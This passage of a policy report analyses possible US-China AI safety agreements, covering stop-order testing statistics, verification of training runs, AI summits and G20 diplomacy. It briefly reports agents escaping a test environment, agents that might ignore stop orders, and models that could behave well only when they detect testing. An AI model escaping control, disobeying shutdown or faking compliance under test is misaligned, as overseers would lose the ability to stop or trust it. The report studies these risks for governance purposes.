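An agent that disobeys 1% of orders (p = 1%) has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials (n = 300) without a failure, so an agent that disobeys more often than that has at least a 95% chance of failing the test. Even a 1% failure rate matters when there are many agents. More than 1,200 agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July, and if 1% of that number disobeyed an order to stop, 12 would keep running. To show with similar confidence that fewer than one order in 10,000 fails, the testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

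The calculation also assumes that each trial is an independent chance to catch the agent misbehaving. A model that detects that it is being tested could obey in 30,000 trials and still disobey outside testing, and TC260's examples suggest that some models might. The two sides would probably also disagree about who runs the trials, since neither wants the other's engineers to have access to its unreleased models.

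The last addition is a consequence, which gives the complete text:

Each government will require its frontier developers to be able to stop every agent within five minutes if the agent is built on a model that can carry out a multi-step cyberattack on its own. Before such a model is released, a national testing body will run 300 trials in which it orders agents built on the model to stop. If any agent fails to stop, the government will block the release until the developer has fixed the fault and the model has passed a new set of trials.

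This sets out what a developer should do, but not what happens if a government lets through a model that failed its tests. Beijing would resist a foreign penalty. OhmyNews reports that the framework's criteria for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Trump would presumably resist a foreign penalty too. A modest answer is to let the injured side suspend its exchange of testing methods, though that might hurt it as much as the offender.

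Even the full text would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The agents escaped during a test, so a check before release might have come too late, and OpenAI could not stop agents it had not noticed. Drafters could require the trials before any agent gets internet access and require companies to monitor their agents. The governments would then have to supervise research inside companies, which is much more than either president has offered.

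### Candidate rules, from the easiest to the hardest

A ban on specified uses would require the least of the two governments. They could promise not to attack hospitals or nuclear command systems with AI, and to punish anyone who uses it to make a biological weapon. The second promise would require almost no new concessions, because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already bans the weapons themselves. But a ban on uses is very hard to check, because a small group can misuse a model on a few computers and a spy agency will hide its own operations. The 2015 US-China agreement on cyber theft was similarly hard to check.

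Testing before release would be more demanding, because companies would have to wait for results. Both countries could build on existing company commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies. METR's original 2024 study found that every policy it examined used capability thresholds, for instance for help with biological weapons. None of the twelve companies is from mainland China, although the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the 2024 Seoul commitments, which asked companies to publish such policies.

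China relies more on standards. Its national safety standard for generative AI took effect in November 2025. It is unclear whether regulators can enforce the stricter measures given how fiercely Chinese companies compete, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, an American translation of the standard. Regulators are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world.

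American proposals go further than American law. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control, much as the government grades nuclear facilities and biology laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. According to Outlook India, China has not proposed such monitors and prefers security assessments and outside testing. The two countries could still agree on the hazard levels and let each government choose its own examiners.

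The next shared concern is the security of model weights. A thief who copies a dangerous model's weights has the model itself and can try to remove its safeguards, which may defeat the purpose of testing it before release. Siddiqui and colleagues found common ground between the US and China on this issue. Biden's order asked developers to report how they protected their weights, the Chinese company Tencent described ways to stop leaks, and TC260 wanted providers to keep training systems separate from those that serve the public.

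Each government may see the other as the most likely thief of its country's model weights. An American laboratory would worry that describing its defences to Chinese inspectors would help China steal them. Each side could instead promise to meet a published standard and have its own auditors confirm that it does. This would have some value even without foreign inspection, because both governments want to keep weights away from terrorists and criminals.

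Conditions on open-weight release would probably burden Chinese companies most, since so many of them publish their models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests a tiered approach, in which the decision to publish weights depends on demonstrated safety and the risk in context. The case for caution is strong, and TC260 itself warns that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that its developer cannot repair every copy.

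GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* examines five kinds of safeguard, which help show how much control a developer gives up by letting people download a model. Monitoring users and controlling access work when people use a model through the developer's service, but not when they run a downloaded copy. Users can also often undo a model's safety training. That leaves removing dangerous material from the training data and testing the model before deciding whether to publish it. A reasonable condition for publishing the strongest models would be to offer them only as a monitored service for some months first, so that testers can find problems while the developer can still fix them.

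Chinese developers defend open weights partly on cybersecurity grounds, and Trump's Action Plan encourages American companies to release open models. Both governments might therefore object to limits on open release. They would more easily agree on a narrow condition for models that exceed a high danger threshold than on a licensing requirement for all open releases.

Limits on the pace of development are the most demanding. In September 2026, several people from the leading American laboratories publicly warned about the danger or speed of their work. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said that people building advanced AI seriously believe it could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said that progress "should be slower" and that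 American competitive pressure did not justify recklessness, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

Negotiators would have to define Altman's "slower" in measurable terms before putting it in an agreement. The parties could cap the computation used in a single training run or set a minimum number of months between model generations. They could also agree to a conditional halt, under which a developer stops work on a model for as long as it poses a risk that nobody can manage. A halt targets the danger most directly, but the two sides would have to agree on when a risk has become unmanageable, probably while one of their companies was losing money.

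Neither government has accepted any limit of these kinds. Trump told the APEC meeting in Shenzhen that he would not allow measures meant to control and stifle the technology, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported. The dialogue Bessent described earlier that month includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

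Beijing's response was more polite, but it did not endorse a slowdown. When reporters asked about the American warnings, Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called for stronger safeguards, repeated that the United Nations should take the lead, and put equal weight on development and security. TC260 is blunter and calls promoting AI innovation the first priority. A freeze at today's level would also leave China behind, so Beijing has a reason to refuse one even if it shares American fears.

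### How each side could check the other

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how one country could check another's large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Building a frontier model takes at least that much computing, while most small and harmless projects take far less. The report draws on a review of earlier research and interviews with 18 experts, but it is a working paper without formal peer review.

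An inspector would need to establish four things:

1. The developer made the declared model in the way it claims.
2. The model really has the properties or test results in the declaration.
3. The known data centres have done no large undeclared work.
4. There are no large hidden data centres.

A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of these checks, so even excellent model tests would be useless if it could train a second model in secret. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checking, each of which would cover all four points. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and spying.

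| Method | What it can detect | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Little alone; they give inspectors a claim to check | Companies publish some test results; the two governments have announced no exchange of declarations |
| Intelligence | Large hidden data centres; plans to cheat | Yes, and each country can use it without the other's consent |
| Inspection with sensors and network taps | Undeclared work in a known data centre | Only in part; engineers have yet to build or prove much of the equipment |
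| Records kept by chips | Which programs a chip ran | Some security features are common; a version that rivals could trust is not |
| Whistleblower channels | A lie about any of the four points | Other fields have them; the two governments have announced none for AI |

A declaration might list a company's data centres, the number of chips in each, its large training runs and the results of its safety tests. The company could add a cryptographic fingerprint of each model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. Inspectors who later examined a model could then confirm that it was the declared one, and the company would not have to hand over the weights in advance. Declarations also make lying riskier, because finding a single undeclared data centre would show that the company's declaration was false.

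Intelligence agencies are best placed to find such buildings. A large data centre needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and some of the equipment is visible in satellite images. The images don't show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers, and a government could spread its chips over many smaller sites. Spies and intercepted messages might reveal what the images don't. However, a government that accuses the other on secret evidence may be unable to convince anyone else without exposing its sources.

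Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more by using a network tap to record the data that chips exchange and comparing it with the declared work. They could also repeat a small part of a training run on separate computers that both sides trust, to see whether it gives the declared result. Power meters would help show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. The host would worry that a tap could copy its model, so both countries would have to examine the devices and keep sensitive data on the site. Baker and colleagues think engineers could add some taps to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware.

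Records kept by the chips could be the most exact way to check compliance. A chip would start only with approved software and log traces of its work, which inspectors could analyse without seeing the model. The main obstacle is that Chinese and American officials would each suspect a hidden backdoor in the other country's chips. China's TC260 already lists backdoors in computing infrastructure, including chips, among its risks. Researchers still need a reliable way to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and developers might have to replace many of the chips they own.

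Whistleblowers need no new technology. A big secret project needs many people, and the chance that somebody talks rises quickly with their number. Suppose that each person who knows about a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year, and that they decide independently. (Both assumptions are invented.) With 50 such people, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

With five people it is only about 10%. A government could also choose loyal staff or frighten the rest. Interviews have a similar weakness, because inspectors may not recognise a good liar.

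An engineer in Hangzhou who reported a secret training run to American inspectors today would risk prosecution, as would an American who gave a company's secrets to Beijing. The agreement would have to make such reports lawful but limit them to violations, so that neither side could use the reporting channel to recruit spies. It would also need to protect the engineer's family. The channel could be ready sooner than most of the technical methods, but few Chinese staff would probably trust it at first.

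Baker and colleagues believe that states could eventually become confident in checks like these. Until engineers make much more progress, a determined government could probably get round the equipment, and states would have to rely mainly on the methods that depend on people. Bans on small-scale misuse are the rules both governments could accept most easily, but the checks work worst for them. The checks work best for limits on large training runs, which neither government wants.

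### Estimating the size of a training run

To check a cap on training, inspectors would need to estimate how many calculations a data centre has done. The basic formula is

operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second at its best. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose that inspectors count 20,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation. All these inputs are assumptions, chosen to be easy to follow. Then

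20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 operations

Inspectors can count chips and days fairly reliably, but utilisation is harder to measure. At 30% utilisation the total would be 4.7 × 10^25, and at 50% it would be 7.8 × 10^25. If the two governments had set a cap of 6 × 10^25, the inspectors could not tell from this estimate alone whether the company had exceeded it.

They could compare the result with the company's declaration. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter of the model and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Suppose the company declares a model with 400 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens:

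6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

The declared model accounts for only about 60% of the first estimate. The chips may have run at 25% utilisation because of frequent breakdowns, or the company may have used the remaining capacity to serve customers or train a second model. The inspectors would now know to ask first for maintenance records and the network data from the unexplained hours.

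How often inspectors need to visit depends on the size of the data centre. A site with 200,000 of the same chips could do all 6.2 × 10^25 operations in nine days, so monthly inspections might miss the training run. A hidden site with 2,000 chips would need about two and a half years, by which time the model might be out of date.

Much smaller sites could exceed a lower cap. MIRI, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025 with a cap of 10^24 operations. The hidden site with 2,000 chips could reach that in about two weeks. MIRI's draft would therefore require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would subject many universities and small companies to inspection.

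A cap on operations is also only a rough substitute for a cap on danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation, so a limit that stops a dangerous model this year might allow one next year. The governments would have to keep lowering the number, and each reduction would require more inspectors in more buildings.

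## Bringing China into wider forums, and how a bilateral rule spreads

Even perfect inspections in the United States and China would not be enough to enforce a cap on training, because a company could build its data centre in a third country and anyone can download an open-weight model. Other states would eventually have to accept the same rules. Governments have sometimes invited China to a large meeting and negotiated a text there, and sometimes agreed on something in a small group first and asked the rest to join later.

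### Who signed at the AI summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It invited China during a row over alleged Chinese spying in Parliament, according to Heren's *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* (2023). Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep an agreement made at such a summit, according to Forrest and Devlin's *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (2023). Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement".

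Sunak replied that any serious strategy for AI had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Some of China's critics agreed. The Conservative MP Bob Seely told Forrest and Devlin that China might "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", but he still thought it wrong to exclude the Chinese before the conversation had started.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to the AI Safety Summit, where he spoke in the opening session. All 28 countries present and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular worries. The declaration commits them to study these risks together and keep meeting, but sets no limit on what anyone may build.

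Sunak left China out of the second day. Ten countries and the EU met ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to discuss how governments could help test new models before release. The British government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants. China had therefore helped describe the danger but was not in the smaller group of American partners that began working on a response.

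The next summit was in Seoul in May 2024, a week after American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva. Ten countries and the EU, the same group as on the second day at Bletchley, joined the leaders' declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU then signed a longer statement, agreeing to develop thresholds for "severe" risks. These would cover models that help people acquire chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. China took part in the ministers' talks but did not sign, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Of the 28 countries that had signed at Bletchley, only Brazil, China and Ireland are not listed in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

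The positions were reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China joined about 60 countries in signing a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice president, attacked heavy regulation in his speech and warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. Britain complained that the statement had too little practical detail on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the statement contained little about extreme harm.

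The United States, China and more than 80 other governments endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026. The declaration deals mainly with spreading the benefits of AI and contains only voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

| Forum | United States | China | What it offered on extreme harm |
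|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Recognition of possible catastrophic harm |
| Bletchley testing session, November 2023 | Took part | Not invited | Government help with tests before release |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | A promise to define severe risks |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | Very little |
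| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Very little |
| UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Voted against its members | Supported it | Reviews of evidence, without recommendations |
| G20 "Carolina Principles", 2026 | Proposed them | Endorsed them | Advice against creating new AI regulators |

### Institutes and scientific panels

The governments that met on the second day at Bletchley later built a network of national AI safety institutes. They announced it in Seoul, and the institutes held their first full meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have run tests together, including a 2025 exercise in ten languages. Mandarin was one of the languages, but no Chinese institute took part. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the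 network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

China had no institute to send when the network began. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in Paris three months after the San Francisco meeting, was partly a response to this. It brings together bodies such as Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), and its members do the testing themselves. This loose structure need not keep the association out, since the institutes already in the network differ a lot. The EU's member, for example, is a regulator. The obstacle is political, because the network's members share testing methods that Washington does not want China to have. Singapore could pass on the less sensitive methods, since it belongs to the network and hosts research meetings that Chinese laboratories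 attend.

China has had a more secure place in the scientific reports. At Bletchley, Sunak got countries to agree to an international review of the evidence, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and every country promised to nominate experts. The review, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, published the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 with advisers from some 30 countries, including the United States and China. China still backed the second edition, published in February 2026, though the United States no longer did.

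The United Nations now has a similar body, an independent panel of 40 scientists. The General Assembly created it in 2025 together with an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel presented its first report in Geneva that July. Its co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they feared politicising the evidence, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

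All 193 UN members could attend the Geneva dialogue, and the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before it opened. Governments were the only group that ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. This partly explains the texts from Paris and New Delhi. A country with few data centres has more reason to ask for computers and training than for limits on models that only two countries can build.

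### Did it help to have China in the room?

The best argument for inviting China is that rules that exclude it miss part of the danger. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A pact that included every country except China would therefore cover at most 85% of this computing power, and one without only the United States at most 25%. The 85% figure overstates how much of the danger a pact without China would cover, because a single Chinese open-weight model could reach users in every country that had signed.

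The Bletchley declaration brought China into a shared description of the risks, and the scientific reports have built on it. In a July 2026 meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants said the reports' categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk now appear in Chinese AI law. The remark is anonymous and hard to verify. If it is right, it is better evidence for including China than its signature on any declaration, because it would show that Chinese officials have used the shared categories in domestic law.

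Supporters of inclusion also argue that a state left out will build rival institutions. The timing of China's initiatives only partly supports this. Xi launched his Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit, when China already had its invitation. Beijing proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, after the safety institutes had formed their network without China, but also after the Paris summit, where China had been welcome. China would probably have offered training and infrastructure to poorer countries even if it had joined the network.

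Opponents of inclusion fear that China will learn secrets. Sunak responded by keeping company access and testing for the second day. No leak from the Bletchley meeting has come to light, but this is weak evidence that none occurred, since successful spying can go undetected. Still, the first day dealt mostly with general risks, so there was probably little to steal.

Some evidence supports the fear that China would weaken the texts. Without its signature, the ministers in Seoul agreed to work on specific thresholds, which the Bletchley declaration had not mentioned. However, a Chinese delegation was present in Seoul and the ministers did not have to drop the thresholds, and the Paris summit nine months later produced no agreed thresholds. The Bletchley summit, which included China, also dealt with extreme harm far more directly than the later summits did. The host's aims seem to have mattered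 more than who attended. Britain wanted to discuss catastrophe, France investment and India development.

Truss's concern about surveillance is the hardest to dismiss. The Bletchley signatories agreed that privacy and human rights need attention, but also that countries may classify risks according to their "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". China could sign this without changing how its police operate, and could cite its signature as proof of responsible conduct. No one has shown that the summit made Chinese surveillance worse, but the summit did nothing to restrain it. An agreement limited to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would give Beijing less to boast about than a general charter for "human-centric" AI.

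Truss also predicted that China would not keep its word. The summits have not tested this, because their texts contained almost no commitments that anyone could check. Since 2025, the United States has been the country most often missing from these texts.

### China's own proposals

Premier Li Qiang presented China's alternative at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after Trump published his AI Action Plan. The conference issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan, and Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The plan, which is not binding, backs the UN's scientific panel and dialogue and calls for work on safety testing, but most of it is about computing, data, energy and help for developing countries. A year later, China's economic planning commission released another plan for AI cooperation, covering eight areas from computing to security.

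WAICO has gone further than the plan. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found it as an independent intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the organisation's aim as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". At the conference that followed, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he also called for human control of AI and opposed stretching the idea of national security, a complaint about American chip controls.

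WAICO's founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Indonesia and Pakistan. Participants in the July meeting called the organisation an exercise in "optics" with no Western members and few African ones, but the Arabic news site Arab48 counted ten African states among the 29. The criticism that WAICO lacks clear commitments is fairer, because its published aims do not oblige any company to test a model or report an accident. Whether that changes depends on what the members negotiate.

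Washington has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths among friendly countries. It had 24 signatories by June 2026, but critics at the July meeting questioned what it offers them. Some participants also worried that the two groupings would make everyone see AI governance as a choice between two camps. The groupings are not yet mutually exclusive, since Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

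Chinese institutions may have more influence through technical standards. In 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adopted what its supporters call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models behind most AI products. At the ITU's summit in July 2026, CAICT led the launch of an initiative to build shared tests based on this work. A new ITU group on AI in robots also has Chinese leaders. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. If Chinese institutions write them, tests of whether a model refuses forbidden questions could become the norm in other countries.

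### Four ways for a rule to spread

The United States and China have already co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI without a vote. More than 120 countries, including China, had co-sponsored it. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, also without a vote, and the United States was among more than 140 co-sponsors.

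Under this procedure, one government drafts a resolution, revises it in private talks to win support, and collects co-sponsors before the Assembly decides. China could accept general language on safety, and the United States did not want to oppose aid to poor countries, so each had a reason to support the other's resolution. Both resolutions left out military uses and neither is binding, but their wording gives later negotiators an agreed starting point.

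The Group of 20 (G20) is smaller and includes both powers. In 2019 it adopted AI principles drawn from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries and do not include China. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, read 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI. He takes this as a sign of steady cooperation, but diplomats may have removed anything contentious, and the United States and China kept racing to build better models regardless.

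In 2026 the G20's technology ministers unanimously backed an American text, the Carolina Principles, a few weeks before Xi visited Washington. According to Eastland's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, the principles favour separate rules for each industry and advise against new regulatory bodies for AI. China's support shows that the two powers can agree on a text quickly when it requires little of them, so the G20 can spread a weak rule as easily as a strong one.

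A rule has more effect once it enters national law. After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders endorsed the Basel III standards, which require banks to hold more capital. The United States, China and other members then wrote their own versions into law. They could do so because each already had a bank regulator. Few countries have a regulator with similar powers over AI developers, and the Carolina Principles discourage them from creating one. Governments can at least adopt common definitions. The EU based the definition of AI in its AI Act closely on the OECD's, and New York and California have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident.

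The UN Security Council offers a faster route, because it can bind every state. In 2004 it ordered all countries to pass laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The United States and China each have a veto, so almost nothing binding on AI can pass without their agreement. If they agreed on a rule against AI-assisted bioterrorism, they would still need nine of the 15 votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France.

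### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The best example of a US-China rule that became international is an agreement not to hack for profit. For years, American officials had accused Chinese military hackers of stealing designs and business plans and passing them to Chinese companies. The Justice Department charged five Chinese officers in 2014, and the White House signalled in 2015 that it was preparing sanctions. On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, he and Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" such theft.

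The promise covered only the theft of intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". It still allowed ordinary espionage, so it would not have forbidden the recent theft of more than 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office by hackers whom American officials linked to China. Each government could also use the word "knowingly" as an excuse if its hackers were moonlighting. To prove a breach, investigators had to establish who had broken in, what the state had known and why it wanted the files.

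Other governments quickly copied the rule. Britain agreed on similar wording with China in October. G20 leaders adopted the rule in Turkey in mid-November, seven weeks after the Washington announcement, and made it slightly stricter by dropping "knowingly". Australia and Canada made their own agreements with China in 2017.

For a while the hacking declined. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups it suspected of working from China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But its figures began to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The criminal charges and the threat of sanctions may have had an effect by then. Xi was also bringing the armed forces under tighter control, and in late 2015 he reorganised the units responsible for hacking. FireEye could count only the break-ins it found, so a shift to fewer, better hidden attacks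 would also have lowered its figures. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted break-ins at seven American firms within three weeks of the announcement.

The agreement probably contributed to the decline but was not its main cause. Xi had other motives for restraint, and the agreement gave him a public reason for it. The 1988 nuclear test experiment similarly helped governments that had already decided to cooperate.

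By 2018 American officials were saying that China had resumed the old practice. In December the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general, Rod Rosenstein, said this broke the 2015 commitment. China denied the accusations. By then Trump had put tariffs on Chinese goods, partly because of technology theft, so Beijing had less to gain from keeping the commitment.

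Wider adoption still made a difference. When Britain condemned the same hacking campaign, it accused China of breaking its commitments to Britain and to the G20. Without those commitments, Britain could only have complained about a breach of someone else's agreement. An AI rule could spread in the same way and give many countries the right to object. They would also inherit any gaps in the wording, so it would be better for the United States and China to agree on what the rule means before the G20 adopts it.

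### What other countries would want in return

Many governments dislike the idea of two powers writing the rules for a technology that affects everyone. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Australians have a concrete reason to agree, because an American company's agent entered their health portal, yet Australia would have no place on a direct line between Washington and Beijing.

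Giving every pair of countries its own line would be clumsy. Twenty countries would need 190 lines (20 × 19 ÷ 2), but only 20 if they all reported to a shared office. The International Atomic Energy Agency already serves as that office for nuclear accidents. Washington and Beijing could start with their own channel and later let a shared office pass on alerts that concern other countries.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how a two-power draft can gain wider support. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union put identical drafts before a disarmament conference in Geneva. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to giving up the bomb while the great powers kept theirs. They won changes, including a duty on the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Nearly every state has since joined, although India never accepted the division between states allowed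 nuclear weapons and states denied them, and many members complain that the nuclear powers have not done what they promised.

A bargain on AI might give other countries access to safe models and computing power, or a share in the testing. Xi is already offering training, which is one reason WAICO could attract members. The United States offers access to its technology through Pax Silica. Poorer countries would see a US-China safety rule without such benefits as a way of keeping AI for those who already have it.

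But waiting for every country to agree would probably mean waiting indefinitely. Stokel-Walker reported that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN dialogue cannot impose limits on either power, but can help other countries with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Participants in the July meeting doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific problems, such as accidents with open-weight models. A bilateral deal is therefore more useful as a draft that other countries can amend than as a finished rule.

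### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain hopes to organise the amendments. It takes over the G20 presidency from the United States this month. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that he would put AI "at the heart" of the presidency and work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*. He presented Britain as an honest broker and took the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis as his model. In that response, small working groups agreed on principles for each country to carry out at home, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

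Burnham gave more detail to a committee of MPs on 30 November, after a cyberattack on the British welfare ministry that he said had used AI tools. He wants leaders to agree on a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point' Before Manchester G20* lists its four parts:

1. People stay in control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong.
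2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
3. Independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks.
4. The public benefits, for instance through science and medicine.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami. Officials will promote the four ideas privately there, but the summit is not expected to have a session on AI. Drafting would start with the leaders' personal negotiators, who usually settle the outline by March, according to the Greek site Enikos, summarising a Politico investigation.

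The first idea is close to what Xi already says and to what Bessent has said about military decisions. The third will be harder. A June 2026 American executive order lets the government see some new models up to 30 days before release, but only if developers volunteer, and it rules out mandatory licensing. China prefers to run its own assessments. Trump will also ask the leaders in Miami to adopt the Carolina Principles. Burnham could argue that existing bodies such as his institute can do the checking without a new regulator. But that institute depends on companies' goodwill, and Anthropic has reportedly withheld its latest model from it, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*.

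Some British officials would start with standards that companies largely police themselves and leave formal regulation for later, because the United States, China or both would probably resist it. One person close to the talks described the approach as something like a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could do useful work without Washington or Beijing, since developers want to sell in its member countries, but it could not bind laboratories that stayed outside.

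A Labour MP was less impressed, telling Politico that the plan was a mess and that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. King Charles III has gathered companies behind a separate set of principles, which he launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The principles are not meant to shape future regulation. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) lists executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among the guests, but no Chinese company.

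Burnham's timetable is also a problem, because he told the MPs himself that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. Incident reporting is probably the part he could bring forward, because Chinese rules and Californian law already require some reports, and Trump and Xi have agreed in principle to warn each other. Once the US and Chinese governments have a definition of a serious incident, British negotiators could ask for it and offer it to the rest of the G20 before the summit in Manchester.

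## Why competition makes agreement hard

Britain can offer the G20 a US-China definition of a serious AI incident only if the two governments first agree on one. But each is trying to build stronger AI than the other, and officials who fear an accident may still decide that losing the race would be worse. A small game with invented numbers helps show when they would choose restraint.

### When restraint pays

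Two countries each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or race. The table shows how well a country does given its own choice (the row) and its rival's (the column). Higher numbers are better.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

A country that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races too. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

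Now suppose that racing does harm h to both countries, even if only one of them races. An escaped AI agent or an engineered virus could spread from one country to the other.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 − h |
| Race | 4 − h | 2 − h |

If the rival restrains itself, restraint is now better when h is greater than 1, because 3 is then more than 4 − h. If the rival races, racing is still better by one point because the harm happens either way.

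A country rarely knows what its rival will do. If it thinks the rival will restrain itself with probability p, it can expect these results on average:

Restraint: 3p + (1 − h)(1 − p)

Racing: (4 − h)p + (2 − h)(1 − p)

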